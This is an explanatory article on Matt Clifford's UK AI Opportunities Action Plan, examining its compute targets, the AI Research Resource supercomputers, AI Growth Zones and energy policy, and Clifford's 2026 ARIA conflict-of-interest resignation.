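# Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan: compute, AI Growth Zones and energy

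## What Clifford proposed in January 2025 and his case for national computing capacity

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* is a set of 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence that the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the British government. Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, commissioned it within days of Labour's election victory in July 2024, and the government published it on 13 January 2025. Most of the plan deals with data, skills, regulation and the use of AI in public services. The first six recommendations cover the computers that AI runs on, and the sites and electricity those computers need.

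Clifford co-founded Entrepreneurs First, a firm that backs people before they have a company to invest in. He led preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for Rishi Sunak's government, and he designed the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He became chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, in July 2022. Prime Minister Keir Starmer made him his AI adviser when the plan came out, and Clifford says he held the post until summer 2025. A minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that the role was unpaid (Parallel Parliament, *Matt Clifford*, 2025). The UK government's published declaration of his interests lists unpaid directorships at Code First Girls and Entrepreneur First C.I.C. It also required him to disclose any private interest that might conflict, or seem to conflict, with his public duties.

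### Compute, and why it needs land and power

"Compute" is the field's word for processing power. AI developers use it to train models and to run them. In training, they run vast amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve, which can take thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes little compute, but the total grows with every user and every task. Compute is counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps. Clifford estimates in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that the leading models of 2024 took 10,000 times as much compute to train as those of 2019.

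The chips sit in data centres, and nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat, so a site needs cooling as well as a large grid connection. The first British site the government proposed would start at 100 megawatts (MW) and might grow to 500. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of national AI systems, points out that operators cannot move computing around without regard to power, cooling, reliability and the delay that distance adds. A country with good researchers may still have nowhere to put the machines if its grid has no spare capacity.

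### The six recommendations and the government's answer

The UK government published its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), with a foreword by Starmer, on the same day as the plan and marked all six infrastructure recommendations "Agree".

| No. | What Clifford asked for | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months, with a 10-year investment commitment behind it | A compute strategy in spring 2025 and a 10-year roadmap |
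| 2 | At least 20 times the capacity of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the public group of AI supercomputers, by 2030, starting within six months | A new supercomputer that would at least double the AIRR; the rest of the route in the compute strategy |
| 3 | Programme directors with the autonomy to award large blocks of public compute to national priorities | Plans for mission-focused allocation in the compute strategy |
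| 4 | AI Growth Zones, with streamlined planning approval and faster access to clean power, and at least one named quickly | A first zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, if a public-private partnership could be agreed; a process for choosing others by spring 2025 |
| 5 | Action on the environmental and security risks of AI infrastructure, and support for novel hardware, including from British firms | An approach in the compute strategy |
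| 6 | Compute partnerships with like-minded countries | An approach in the compute strategy |

Where the government answered "Agree", it sometimes promised less than Clifford had requested. He had asked for ten years of investment, and the government offered a ten-year roadmap that committed no money itself. Five of its six answers left the detail to a compute strategy, which was published a few months late, in July 2025, as the Compute Roadmap. For the zones, Clifford had also suggested a dedicated planning category for data centres and tax or similar reliefs for those that house AI, but the government's response adopted neither. He had named Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a possible pilot because it had land and a large power supply, and the government chose it the day it responded.

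The government added the AI Energy Council, a well-known part of the programme, in its response to Clifford's plan. The technology and energy secretaries would chair this forum together. Clifford's six infrastructure recommendations do not include it. He asked for faster provision of clean power inside the zones and for attention to sustainability, but did not propose a body to oversee either. Press coverage confused the government's proposals with Clifford's from the start. UKTN's *Matt Clifford calls for AI Growth Zones with speedy planning approval* (2025), for instance, listed the Council among his fifty proposals.

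### Clifford's argument

Clifford argues that the government must secure access to enough compute, but he concedes that Britain does not need to own or operate all of it and that the state's own share will be small. He divides the supply into three kinds.

Sovereign compute is AI computing that the public sector owns or allocates. It is meant to let ministers act quickly and independently, whether to direct computing to research missions, give academics and start-ups the means to train models, or keep critical services running "in times of market disruption". Clifford expects that it will almost certainly be the smallest part of the total. Its small size is also why recommendation 3 matters to him. It would achieve little if spread thinly over many users, so someone must have the authority to concentrate it.

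Private companies own and run domestic compute, which is located in Britain. It is meant to bring jobs, investment and new service businesses that grow up around the data centres. The growth zones are for this kind of compute, and Clifford wants both British and foreign capital to fund it. International compute is capacity abroad that Britain uses through agreements with partners such as EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme. It would give researchers types of machine that Britain lacks. The plan sets no proportions among the three kinds of compute and says no precise method exists for setting them.

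Although compute can be rented, Clifford argues in the plan for building it in Britain, partly because powerful machines attract researchers and founders, and the engineers who build and run them acquire skills that they take to other firms. He calls this "learning by doing" and argues that it has to happen in Britain if the resulting industries are to be British. The plan does not estimate how large these effects would be.

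Clifford also argues that investing in AI is an "asymmetric bet". Nobody knows how far AI will advance, he writes, but he thinks investing too little is much more dangerous than investing too much. If progress slows, the country still gains from existing AI and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, others will make the decisions about science, technology and work for a country without a stake in advanced AI.

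The computing is meant to support Recommendation 50, which proposes a unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in AI companies, start joint ventures and help British firms reach the front of the field, so that the country becomes an "AI maker" and does not depend wholly on products from elsewhere. The unit could offer companies guaranteed compute and sites in the growth zones, among other things. In return, the state would expect a share of the economic gains and some influence over how the technology is governed. The government agreed to this recommendation too. Its July 2025 Compute Roadmap reserved computing time for the unit, and in 2026 it was followed by a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* traces to Clifford's plan.

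### Does a data centre in Britain give Britain control?

Sovereignty over compute is partly a question of who could switch the machines off, and for domestic compute that depends heavily on the operator. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public information on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded who ran each one. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity because few owners publish capacity figures.

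The 48% may understate the American share, because projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value. American firms ran about three-quarters of the rest. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, include plans as well as finished buildings, and are global rather than specific to Britain.

Nationality matters because a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work, just as it can over anything on its territory. Two governments can therefore claim authority over a data centre in Britain with an American operator. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, warned in January 2026 that American cloud companies must obey US law and that US authorities can demand data they store in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim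 does not amount to control, because much depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and treaties. Still, it is reasonable to defend domestic compute on the grounds that the British government at least has a legal claim over a data centre in Britain, which it would lack over one in Virginia.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Andy Hazell, who works with users of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, saw this as the whole case for sovereign AI. Hazell wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) that a country that rents its AI from abroad gives someone else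 the power to switch it off.

The episode is weaker evidence for data centres than it looks. The order applied to the company and its model wherever the hardware stood, so Fable 5 would have become unavailable even on a server in Culham. British users would have been helped by another good model that no foreign government could recall, and machines to run it on. That could be an open model, whose files users download and keep. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) had already described such models as a possible opening for countries like Britain. It could also be a British model. Hazell points to Lumen Sovereign, a coding model that the start-up Cosine was training with support from the Sovereign AI programme and aimed to deliver in late 2026. In either case, the shutdown supports recommendation 50 at least as much as it supports the growth zones.

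Britain also depends on foreign suppliers for chips, including those in its public machines. Isambard-AI runs on about 5,400 Grace Hopper Superchips from the American company Nvidia. Public ownership lets Britain decide who uses them, and installed chips would keep working if a foreign government changed its export rules. But ownership doesn't guarantee that Britain can buy more. Clifford's recommendation 2 asks for a range of hardware suppliers, which would reduce reliance on any one company but not on foreign suppliers as a group.

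Defenders of the policy reply that critics judge it against self-sufficiency, which nobody proposed. In an interview that April for the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026), Clifford called self-sufficiency impossible and perhaps undesirable, and said that even the United States relies on companies all over the world. He wants Britain to have enough important AI companies to give it a seat in international negotiations, something to bargain with, and tax revenue to spend on people who lose out from the technology. Hazell recounts that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a similar argument at London Tech Week in June, saying that sovereignty means having enough leverage to make one's own choices, without owning every layer of the technology.

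This is a sensible standard, but meeting it depends more on the companies than on the buildings. In July 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to Chatham House, while the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's larger projects together looked likely to reach perhaps 2% of global supply. No plausible British building programme would give the country bargaining power through volume, but a chip, a model or a service that other countries want might.

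### Is the bet a good one?

Clifford's asymmetry is easier to accept for a small investment than for a large one. The plan doesn't estimate the cost of investing too much or too little, so it's unclear how much would be too much. In a footnote, Clifford expects a pound spent on AI chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing as it did when he wrote the plan. That would make the twentyfold target cheaper to reach, but buying early would mean paying much more for the same capacity. Clifford would reply that waiting also has drawbacks, because researchers' needs grow every year and Britain has to "run to stand still".

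If demand were weak, investors would bear most of the loss on an empty private data centre, although the public would have given up land and grid capacity that others could have used. Taxpayers would bear all of the loss on an idle public supercomputer.

The more serious objection is that the money and effort could do more elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues suggest that countries whose data centres depend on foreign operators might prefer to spend on AI applications or on training workers. Clifford has said that some in the Treasury think Britain does not need domestic compute because it can buy what it wants on the open market. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that Britain should not try to out-build the United States or China, because money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular.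 Britain should instead aim for enough sovereign capacity at home to run the AI that critical services need, and give any surplus to start-ups, universities and joint projects with other middle powers.

Clifford answered the Treasury view in the BBC interview. He compared it to Nick Clegg's argument, when Clegg was deputy prime minister, that new nuclear power stations were not worth starting because they would not produce electricity until about 2022. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine sent energy prices soaring. Clifford thinks running AI models will become one of the economy's most important inputs within ten years. He argues that Britain can buy this computing capacity abroad most of the time, but cannot count on always being able to.

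This is a persuasive argument for insurance, and June's shutdown made it more so. But such insurance requires only a reserve that can keep hospitals, banks and government running. Chatham House recommends roughly that, and it is far smaller than a national building boom. The case for building more rests on spillovers and learning by doing, the part of the plan with the least evidence behind it. The Tony Blair Institute favours more building, but its *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* argues that growth zones alone cannot close the gap between Britain's supply of compute and its likely needs, and that the government must also reform planning and energy more widely.

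Asked in April 2026 what a prime minister should do first, Clifford chose getting British businesses to use AI. He said that most of the gains from a general-purpose technology go to those who adopt it, and that building out the railways mattered far more than inventing the steam engine. British firms can do much of that adoption with models that run abroad, as long as they keep access to them. Clifford still defended domestic compute in the same conversation. He said the government had done well at the parts of the plan it could carry out directly but had struggled wherever planning, infrastructure or energy was involved. He singled out the growth zones as slower than he would have liked, and blamed objectors' power to block building and what he called the highest electricity prices in Europe. He credited Starmer for his support.

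### Anthropic and ARIA

On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Clifford was joining as managing director of international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He wrote that people everywhere want "real agency" over how AI is built and used, and that Anthropic takes that seriously, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He planned to keep chairing ARIA.

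Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in the committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests public money in research, much of it involving AI. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, what would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

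Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, at the request of Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, while the government looked for a successor. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told the campaigner and writer Tom Darling that nobody had asked him to go.

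Darling (2026) argues in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* that the problem goes beyond ARIA, because British start-ups will now compete for contracts with a lobbyist who knows every senior politician and official who matters, and who gained that access as the start-ups' supposed champion. ARIA holds a licence for Anthropic's products, and in August Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing deal with the British company Nscale, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Entrepreneurs First, where Clifford remains non-executive chair, has funded the chip company Olix, one of the firms that Hazell thinks could gain from a £150 million government commitment to buy new British-made AI chips. Nobody has alleged that Clifford acted improperly, and Anthropic says he took no part in its commercial discussions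 with ARIA and could not see them. The plan predates the job by some twenty months, so its arguments can be judged separately from it, but from now on Clifford will be commenting on British computing as an executive of a company that buys a great deal of it.

Chris McDonald (2026), the minister for science, innovation and investment, replied for the government on 18 September. He wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him in August, including recusal from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Until 6 November, the department also barred ARIA from agreeing partnerships with Anthropic and required it to report every fortnight on how the safeguards were being used. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures and asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest.

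## Public supercomputers: from the twentyfold target to the machines of 2026

### The first machines and the money Labour shelved

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Research Resource in 2023 so that British researchers could use AI chips without renting them from a cloud company. Most of the £250 million for its first phase paid for two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. Isambard-AI reaches about 216 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second) on the test used for the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dawn reaches about 19. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, puts the cost of Isambard-AI at £225 million and describes its room as about half the size of a tennis court.

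Sunak's ministers had promised much more: £500 million to enlarge the AIRR and £800 million for an "exascale" machine at Edinburgh, which could do a billion billion high-precision calculations a second. Labour shelved both in August 2024, a month after taking office, saying the previous government had announced them without setting aside the £1.3 billion they needed. The Conservatives disputed this, and the argument over Edinburgh lasted a long time.

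Peter Kyle opened his evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that November by saying that the Budget had raised his department's research budget by 8.5% in real terms (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024), so Labour was not cutting research spending in general. But when the Action Plan appeared two months later, Edinburgh still had no new machine. Clifford had left non-AI supercomputing out of his review and asked ministers to settle the exascale question as soon as possible. The industry association techUK pointed out in *The UK's AI moment* that ministers had not committed to it.

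### What twenty times the capacity would buy

Clifford explains the twentyfold target in two footnotes, one on price and one on need. If a pound buys eight times as much computing in 2030 as it did in January 2025, twenty times the capacity will cost 2.5 times as much as the original capacity did (20 ÷ 8). That holds only if the government does all its buying in 2030. An eightfold gain over five years is about 52% a year, so a pound spent at the start of 2027 buys only 2.3 times as much as in January 2025, and the same expansion costs nearly nine times as much as the original capacity.

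The target is harder to reconcile with the footnote on need, where Clifford assumes that compute requirements will keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold expansion covers about 2.2 years of growth, and five years of growth would require a 1,024-fold expansion. Clifford describes the expansion as running to stand still, but an AIRR that hit its target in 2030 would have about 2% of the capacity needed to keep pace.

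The leading developers have enlarged their biggest training runs roughly fourfold a year, but most AIRR users are not attempting anything similar. The government has since had the consultancy Technopolis estimate British demand for compute. According to Salmon, Technopolis forecasts that demand will rise from between 33 and 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100 chip to 1.1 trillion by 2031, nearly doubling every year. At that pace, a twentyfold increase in capacity would keep up with demand for more than four years.

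The Technopolis totals need to be treated with caution, though. Thirty-three billion hours would keep nearly four million H100s busy all year. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand. That would be about five billion hours, but Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips can supply at most 47 million a year. The 15% presumably measures something other than chip-hours. It may come from Technopolis's survey, which the firm says probably over-represents existing users of the national machines.

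Clifford's price footnote is also ambiguous about electricity. He writes that each pound spent on chips in 2030 will "require 4x less power". If he means power per pound, a pound's worth of chips will draw a quarter of the power while doing eight times the work. Spending 2.5 times as much would then cut the AIRR's electricity use to 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 63% of its present level, and chips would have to become 32 times as efficient in five years. If he means power per FLOP, chips will become four times as efficient and the larger AIRR will use 20 ÷ 4, or five times, as much electricity as now. He probably meant power per FLOP, since a fourfold gain in five years is close to the historical trend. Isambard-AI draws only a few megawatts, so even five times as much would be far below the 100 MW planned for the first stage at Culham.

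A twentyfold AIRR could train several models a year, as Clifford intended, and give hundreds of research teams machines they could not afford themselves, but it could not keep Britain level with the leading American companies. Olson notes that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a single SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, while twenty Isambard-AIs would contain about 108,000. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, told her that one can still build something "good enough" with less, which is surely true for a bank that wants reports summarised.

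### The Compute Roadmap's £2 billion

In July 2025, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) backed the target with a commitment of up to £2 billion by 2030, including over £1 billion for the AIRR and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh. The commitment covered about half of the ten years Clifford had wanted, but the government promised to renew it at the next spending review.

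The Edinburgh money largely restores what Labour had shelved a year earlier. The machine will replace ARCHER2, the national system for scientific modelling, and will also run AI work. DSIT planned to open it in early 2027, with enough computing power to have ranked among the world's top five supercomputers in 2025. It is not part of the AIRR, so it does not count towards the twentyfold target.

DSIT planned to spend about £250 million on the AIRR itself at first and about £750 million from 2027, with annual spending passing £300 million in 2029. The total is about four times the cost of the first phase, so to meet the twentyfold target each pound must buy, on average, five times as much computing as in January 2025. On Clifford's trend, prices reach that level in late 2028. The budget is therefore about right if the department buys late, which would make researchers wait longer. It is too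 small if the department buys early or if running costs take up much of the money.

The government will rent some of the new capacity. DSIT wants the AIRR to combine its own supercomputers with cloud services, and by January 2026 the government had earmarked up to £250 million for cloud, as much as the first instalment. Renting is quick and lets the government change hardware as better chips appear, but it keeps no machine when the contract ends. Renting from a foreign provider also weakens the state's control, even if the servers are in Britain, as DSIT intends.

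### Doubling, sixfold, tenfold: one scale

DSIT measures the target in "AI exaFLOPS" and plans to go from 21 in 2025 to 420 in 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. Isambard-AI reaches only about a fifth of an exaFLOPS on the TOP500 test, because the test uses high-precision arithmetic. AI models can use much less precise numbers, which the same chips process about a hundred times as fast. DSIT does not specify what precision counts towards the target. Chipmakers now advertise speeds at even lower precision, so the AIRR could reach 420 while its useful capacity grows less than twentyfold.

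DSIT's baseline of 21 already included Isambard-AI, which was Sunak's project, and is almost exactly that machine's own rating. Fully opening Isambard-AI in July 2025 was a real achievement, but it brought the AIRR no closer to 420. The government's January 2026 progress report on Clifford's plan nevertheless cited the machine as evidence that ministers were "already making good" on the twentyfold commitment.

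Ministers and universities have since used several other multiples, each of a different quantity.

| Claim | What it multiplies | AI exaFLOPS, on DSIT's scale | Share of the 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least double" (government, January 2025) | The whole AIRR | 42 or more | 10% |
| "Sixfold" (government, January 2026) | Cambridge only | About 30 for the whole AIRR | 7% |
| "10 times" (Bristol, December 2026; unfunded) | Electrical power available for a new machine | About 210 for that machine at today's efficiency | 50% |
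| "20x" (DSIT, July 2025) | The whole AIRR | 420 | 100% |

The Cambridge figure is an estimate based on the TOP500 test, in which Dawn has about one-eleventh of Isambard-AI's speed. A Cambridge site six times as powerful as Dawn would therefore be roughly half as fast as Isambard-AI, though the gain may be smaller in AI arithmetic. At £36 million it is a cheap addition, but it falls well short of the new facility the government promised in its response to Clifford. That facility was to double the AIRR and have a site and suppliers by the end of 2025.

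The government wanted the Cambridge expansion finished by spring 2026. In late April, the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) still described a programme of two clusters, Isambard-AI and Dawn. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

"Tenfold" refers to electricity. The Bristol team told Olson it had secured ten times Isambard-AI's power supply for a larger machine in the field opposite. If chips in 2030 are four times as efficient as Isambard-AI's, that supply could run about 840 AI exaFLOPS, twice the national target, so Bristol, at least, lacks money rather than power.

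The largest sum on offer is another £750 million, which Starmer announced in June 2026 as part of an AI Hardware Plan. Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026), a Malaysian news report, called it a new allocation for a national AI supercomputer. This is separate from the money for Edinburgh, whose machine is mainly for scientific modelling. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), dated 8 December, describes the new machine as an AI supercomputer that mixes several types of hardware. But the sum matches the £750 million that DSIT had already planned to spend on the AIRR from 2027. If it is the same money, Starmer gave an existing budget a purpose rather than adding to it.

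Whichever it is, whether the target is within reach depends on this machine. At Isambard-AI's price, adjusted for Clifford's trend, £750 million spent at the start of 2028 would buy about 240 AI exaFLOPS. Together with an expanded Cambridge, that would bring the AIRR to roughly 270, about two-thirds of the target. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office still described the machine as a commitment it was "advancing".

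A mixture of hardware may also deliver less computing per pound than a single order of the best Nvidia chips. The government accepts that because it wants British suppliers. On 7 December it awarded contracts to three of them, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, and EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that their systems will go into the AIRR. The next day it added £9.8 million for an "AIRR Foundry" at Durham University, where British firms can show customers their hardware running real AI work. This follows Clifford's plan, which asked for a range of suppliers and support for novel British hardware. But it is industrial policy, and the government should judge it by whether the companies find other customers. New chips often arrive late, and the AIRR cannot spend the same money on proven capacity.

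### Who gets time on the machines

Clifford modelled his autonomous programme directors on the managers at ARIA and at DARPA, the American defence research agency, who use their own judgement to place big bets. DSIT adopted much of his language ("Big bets over small wins") in the Roadmap's plans for allocating public compute, but created no such directors.

It set up separate routes to the machines. A general route offers short projects to universities, public bodies and companies. Scientific missions such as fusion and medical research have another route, through structured calls for proposals. The AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit each have a reserved share. This comes closest to what Clifford proposed, because the two bodies can allocate their own shares to projects without asking a panel.

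Olson reports that a committee at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, decides who gets access to Isambard-AI. According to McIntosh-Smith, applications are ranked by quality and checked against government priorities. About three-quarters of the time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, mostly small ones, all free of charge. Oxford researchers are training AI to help design personalised cancer vaccines. An Imperial College team is using NHS data to build a model that might detect Alzheimer's through an early blood test. Cosine, the start-up training a British model with government support, now plans to offer it to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers in early 2027.

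This is a sensible way to run a research facility, but it is close to what Clifford warned against. London Economics, which evaluated the AIRR's first phase for the government, counted 414 projects at 43 universities. If all had run at once on the academic share of Isambard-AI, each would have had about ten chips. Projects run at different times and vary greatly in size, so some get far more, but a portfolio that broad seems unlikely to contain many big bets. Technopolis would spread the machines wider still. It found that references to AI in arts and humanities research had more than tripled in five years and concluded that demand will come from many fields, but papers that mention AI do not necessarily need a supercomputer.

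According to Salmon, London Economics found that the vast majority of users thought access was worth the effort of applying, and about two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. In a May 2026 survey that Olson cites, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without it. Users get this valuable access free, so their opinions are better evidence that the machines work well than that Britain needs twenty times as many. The government also published an estimate that its AI computing investments return six pounds for every pound of public money, which goes further than anything in Clifford's plan. Much of that return must still be to come, because Isambard-AI has been fully open for less than eighteen months.

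Demand is catching up with supply. London Economics judged capacity sufficient during the period it studied but saw signs of strain as the Sovereign AI programme began allocating time. Isambard-AI now runs at more than 90% of capacity, and some applicants have asked for ten times as much time as is available. Demand will always exceed supply when computing is free, but McIntosh-Smith argues that charging would push out projects of social value. A price would favour Cosine over the cancer researchers. Without prices, though, the government learns little about how much each user values the time, so it has more need of people who can allocate it well, and the directors Clifford proposed would be more useful in 2026 than when he proposed them.

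### After DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and disbanded DSIT. Peers soon pressed the new government on its funding and strategy for AI and science, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Most responsibility for the AIRR passed to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which published the London Economics and Technopolis studies in November. The Cabinet Office now shares the AI hardware work, and the two jointly announced the December contracts. Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister.

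The new government has kept the £750 million commitment. In October HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Both bodies have reserved time on the AIRR, so if they grow, competition for the existing machines will probably increase before any large new one opens.

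The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee announced an inquiry into British computing infrastructure on 23 November 2026 and held its first hearing the next day. According to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026), the committee will ask whether Britain's main problem is a shortage of machines or poor access to existing ones. It will also ask whether the public programmes are big enough, how they should complement commercial services, and which capabilities Britain should build, share with partners or buy. Peers will examine what "sovereign" AI means and how far the government can rely on private data centre projects that are not yet under construction. The committee is taking written evidence until 15 January 2027.

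## AI Growth Zones: what they offer developers and what has been built

Private companies are to build most of the computing Clifford wanted in Britain, and the government is using AI Growth Zones to get it built sooner. A single zone should be able to support more than 500 MW, whereas the AIRR would probably draw no more than a few tens of megawatts even at twenty times its 2025 capacity. *Data centres* (2026), by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues at the House of Commons Library, puts Britain's present data centre capacity at about 2 GW and cites a government estimate that the country will need about 6 GW by 2030. Five zones of 500 MW each would provide 2.5 GW of the additional 4 GW.

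### What a developer gets

Councils, regional authorities and companies can all propose a site. A first call in February 2025 drew more than 200 responses, according to a government press release reproduced in UKPOL's *Investors and local authorities gear up* (2025). Formal applications opened on 30 April and have no closing date. The government wants sites that can bring at least 500 MW online by 2030, preferably on former industrial land, according to Computer Weekly's *The UK government’s AI growth zones strategy*. North Lincolnshire Council offered 1.5 GW, but its area is not among the five zones designated so far.

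The programme offered developers little beyond the government's goodwill in its first ten months. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a policy paper published on 13 November, set out most of the benefits and called slow grid connections the "single biggest blocker". The government promised to reserve capacity for the zones at particular points on the grid. Zones and other strategic projects would also have priority when another project left the connections queue. Every data centre in a zone can use a new engineering service that looks for ways around connection delays. The government was also exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines.

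The electricity discount is worth more in some zones than in others. Wind farms in Scotland and northern England sometimes produce more power than the grid can carry south, which adds to the cost of running the system. A data centre nearby can use some of that power, and the government plans to pass on the saving as a discount on each megawatt-hour (MWh). It says a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year, which is the figure for a Scottish site that draws about three-quarters of its maximum power all year round. A data centre with the same power use would save about £47 million in the North East of England and nothing in Wales or Oxfordshire.

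| Benefit | Culham | North East | The two Welsh zones | Lanarkshire | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for grid capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Government policy, delivered through reform of the queue |
| Planning rules that favour data centres | Yes | Yes | No | No | In force for all data centres in England |
| Electricity discount per MWh | None | Up to £14 | None | Up to £24 | Promised from April 2027, subject to legislation |
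| Council keeps all growth in business rates for 25 years | Yes | Yes | No | No | Promised from April 2027 through secondary legislation |
| Money for AI adoption and local start-ups | Up to £5m | Up to £5m | Up to £5m each | Up to £5m | Announced in November 2025 as an initial sum |

Ministers have gone furthest on planning, but they changed the rules for all of England, not just the zones. English councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and developers can ask for the secretary of state to decide their application instead of the council. Within English zones, ministers can also protect land for later expansion. Three of the five zones are in Scotland and Wales, where planning is devolved and the UK government promised only to "work with devolved administrations" on reducing barriers.

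So the Welsh zones get the least, and the North East is the only zone that qualifies for everything in the table. At the end of 2026, though, the discount and the business rates had only been promised. The business rates would be worth £5 million to £10 million a year per site to the council.

### Culham

The government made Culham the first zone on 13 January 2025, a month before it invited anyone else to apply. The government and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the fusion research body based there, said they would look for a private partner to develop one of the country's largest AI data centres. The planned first stage was 100 MW, and the site might later reach 500 MW, the capacity the government would soon ask of other applicants.

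Culham also had a public purpose that the other zones lack. Ministers wanted it to test new public-private models and provide "secure, dedicated public sector computing capacity". In Clifford's terms, its compute would be partly sovereign and partly domestic. The site was also meant to be a testing ground for sustainable energy research.

These extra aims may make a partner harder to find. A company that builds at Culham would have to agree with the government on how much capacity to set aside, at what price and on whose hardware. It would also pay more for power than in a northern zone. Without the discount available in Scotland, it could pay about £16 million more a year at 100 MW and £80 million more at 500 MW. In return, it would get a site with land and a large power supply, in a county with many AI and fusion researchers. That might suit a laboratory, but a company that only wants to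 run finished models cheaply has better options.

There has been little public sign of progress at Culham since. Ministers listed the zone in two updates to Parliament but did not name a developer, a sum of money or an opening date for it. The updates were the UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026) in January and an answer from Baroness Lloyd in May, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026) reproduces. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, which reviews the programme under Burnham, takes its examples of progress from Lanarkshire, South Wales and the North East. Clifford picked Culham because it could move quickly, but it appears to be behind places that joined a year later.

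### The North East

The government designated the North East an AI Growth Zone on 16 September 2025. The zone has sites at Blyth in Northumberland and at Cobalt Park, an office park near Newcastle. According to the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, the investment firm Blackstone had already committed £10 billion to Blyth, and designation brought "the potential for an additional £20 billion" and up to 5,000 jobs.

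DSIT later said the £20 billion was its estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. It was answering a freedom of information request for *Zoned Out* (2026), an investigation of the programme by the anti-corruption nonprofit Spotlight on Corruption. No investor had committed the money. The campaigning writer EuropeanPowell, who advised on the investigation, reports in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) that ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the zone existed, and that nobody was planning further ones.

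OpenAI was due to take up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the zone early in 2026 through Stargate UK, its partnership with Nscale and Nvidia. OpenAI seems to have missed that date, because in August 2026 the government still described Lanarkshire as on course to be "among the first" zones with advanced chips installed.

### Wales

Both Welsh zones date from November 2025. The northern one, centred on Anglesey, is the only zone for which the government commissioned an outside estimate of jobs, from the consultancy Oxford Economics. Ministers named no developer for it or for Culham in their 2026 updates.

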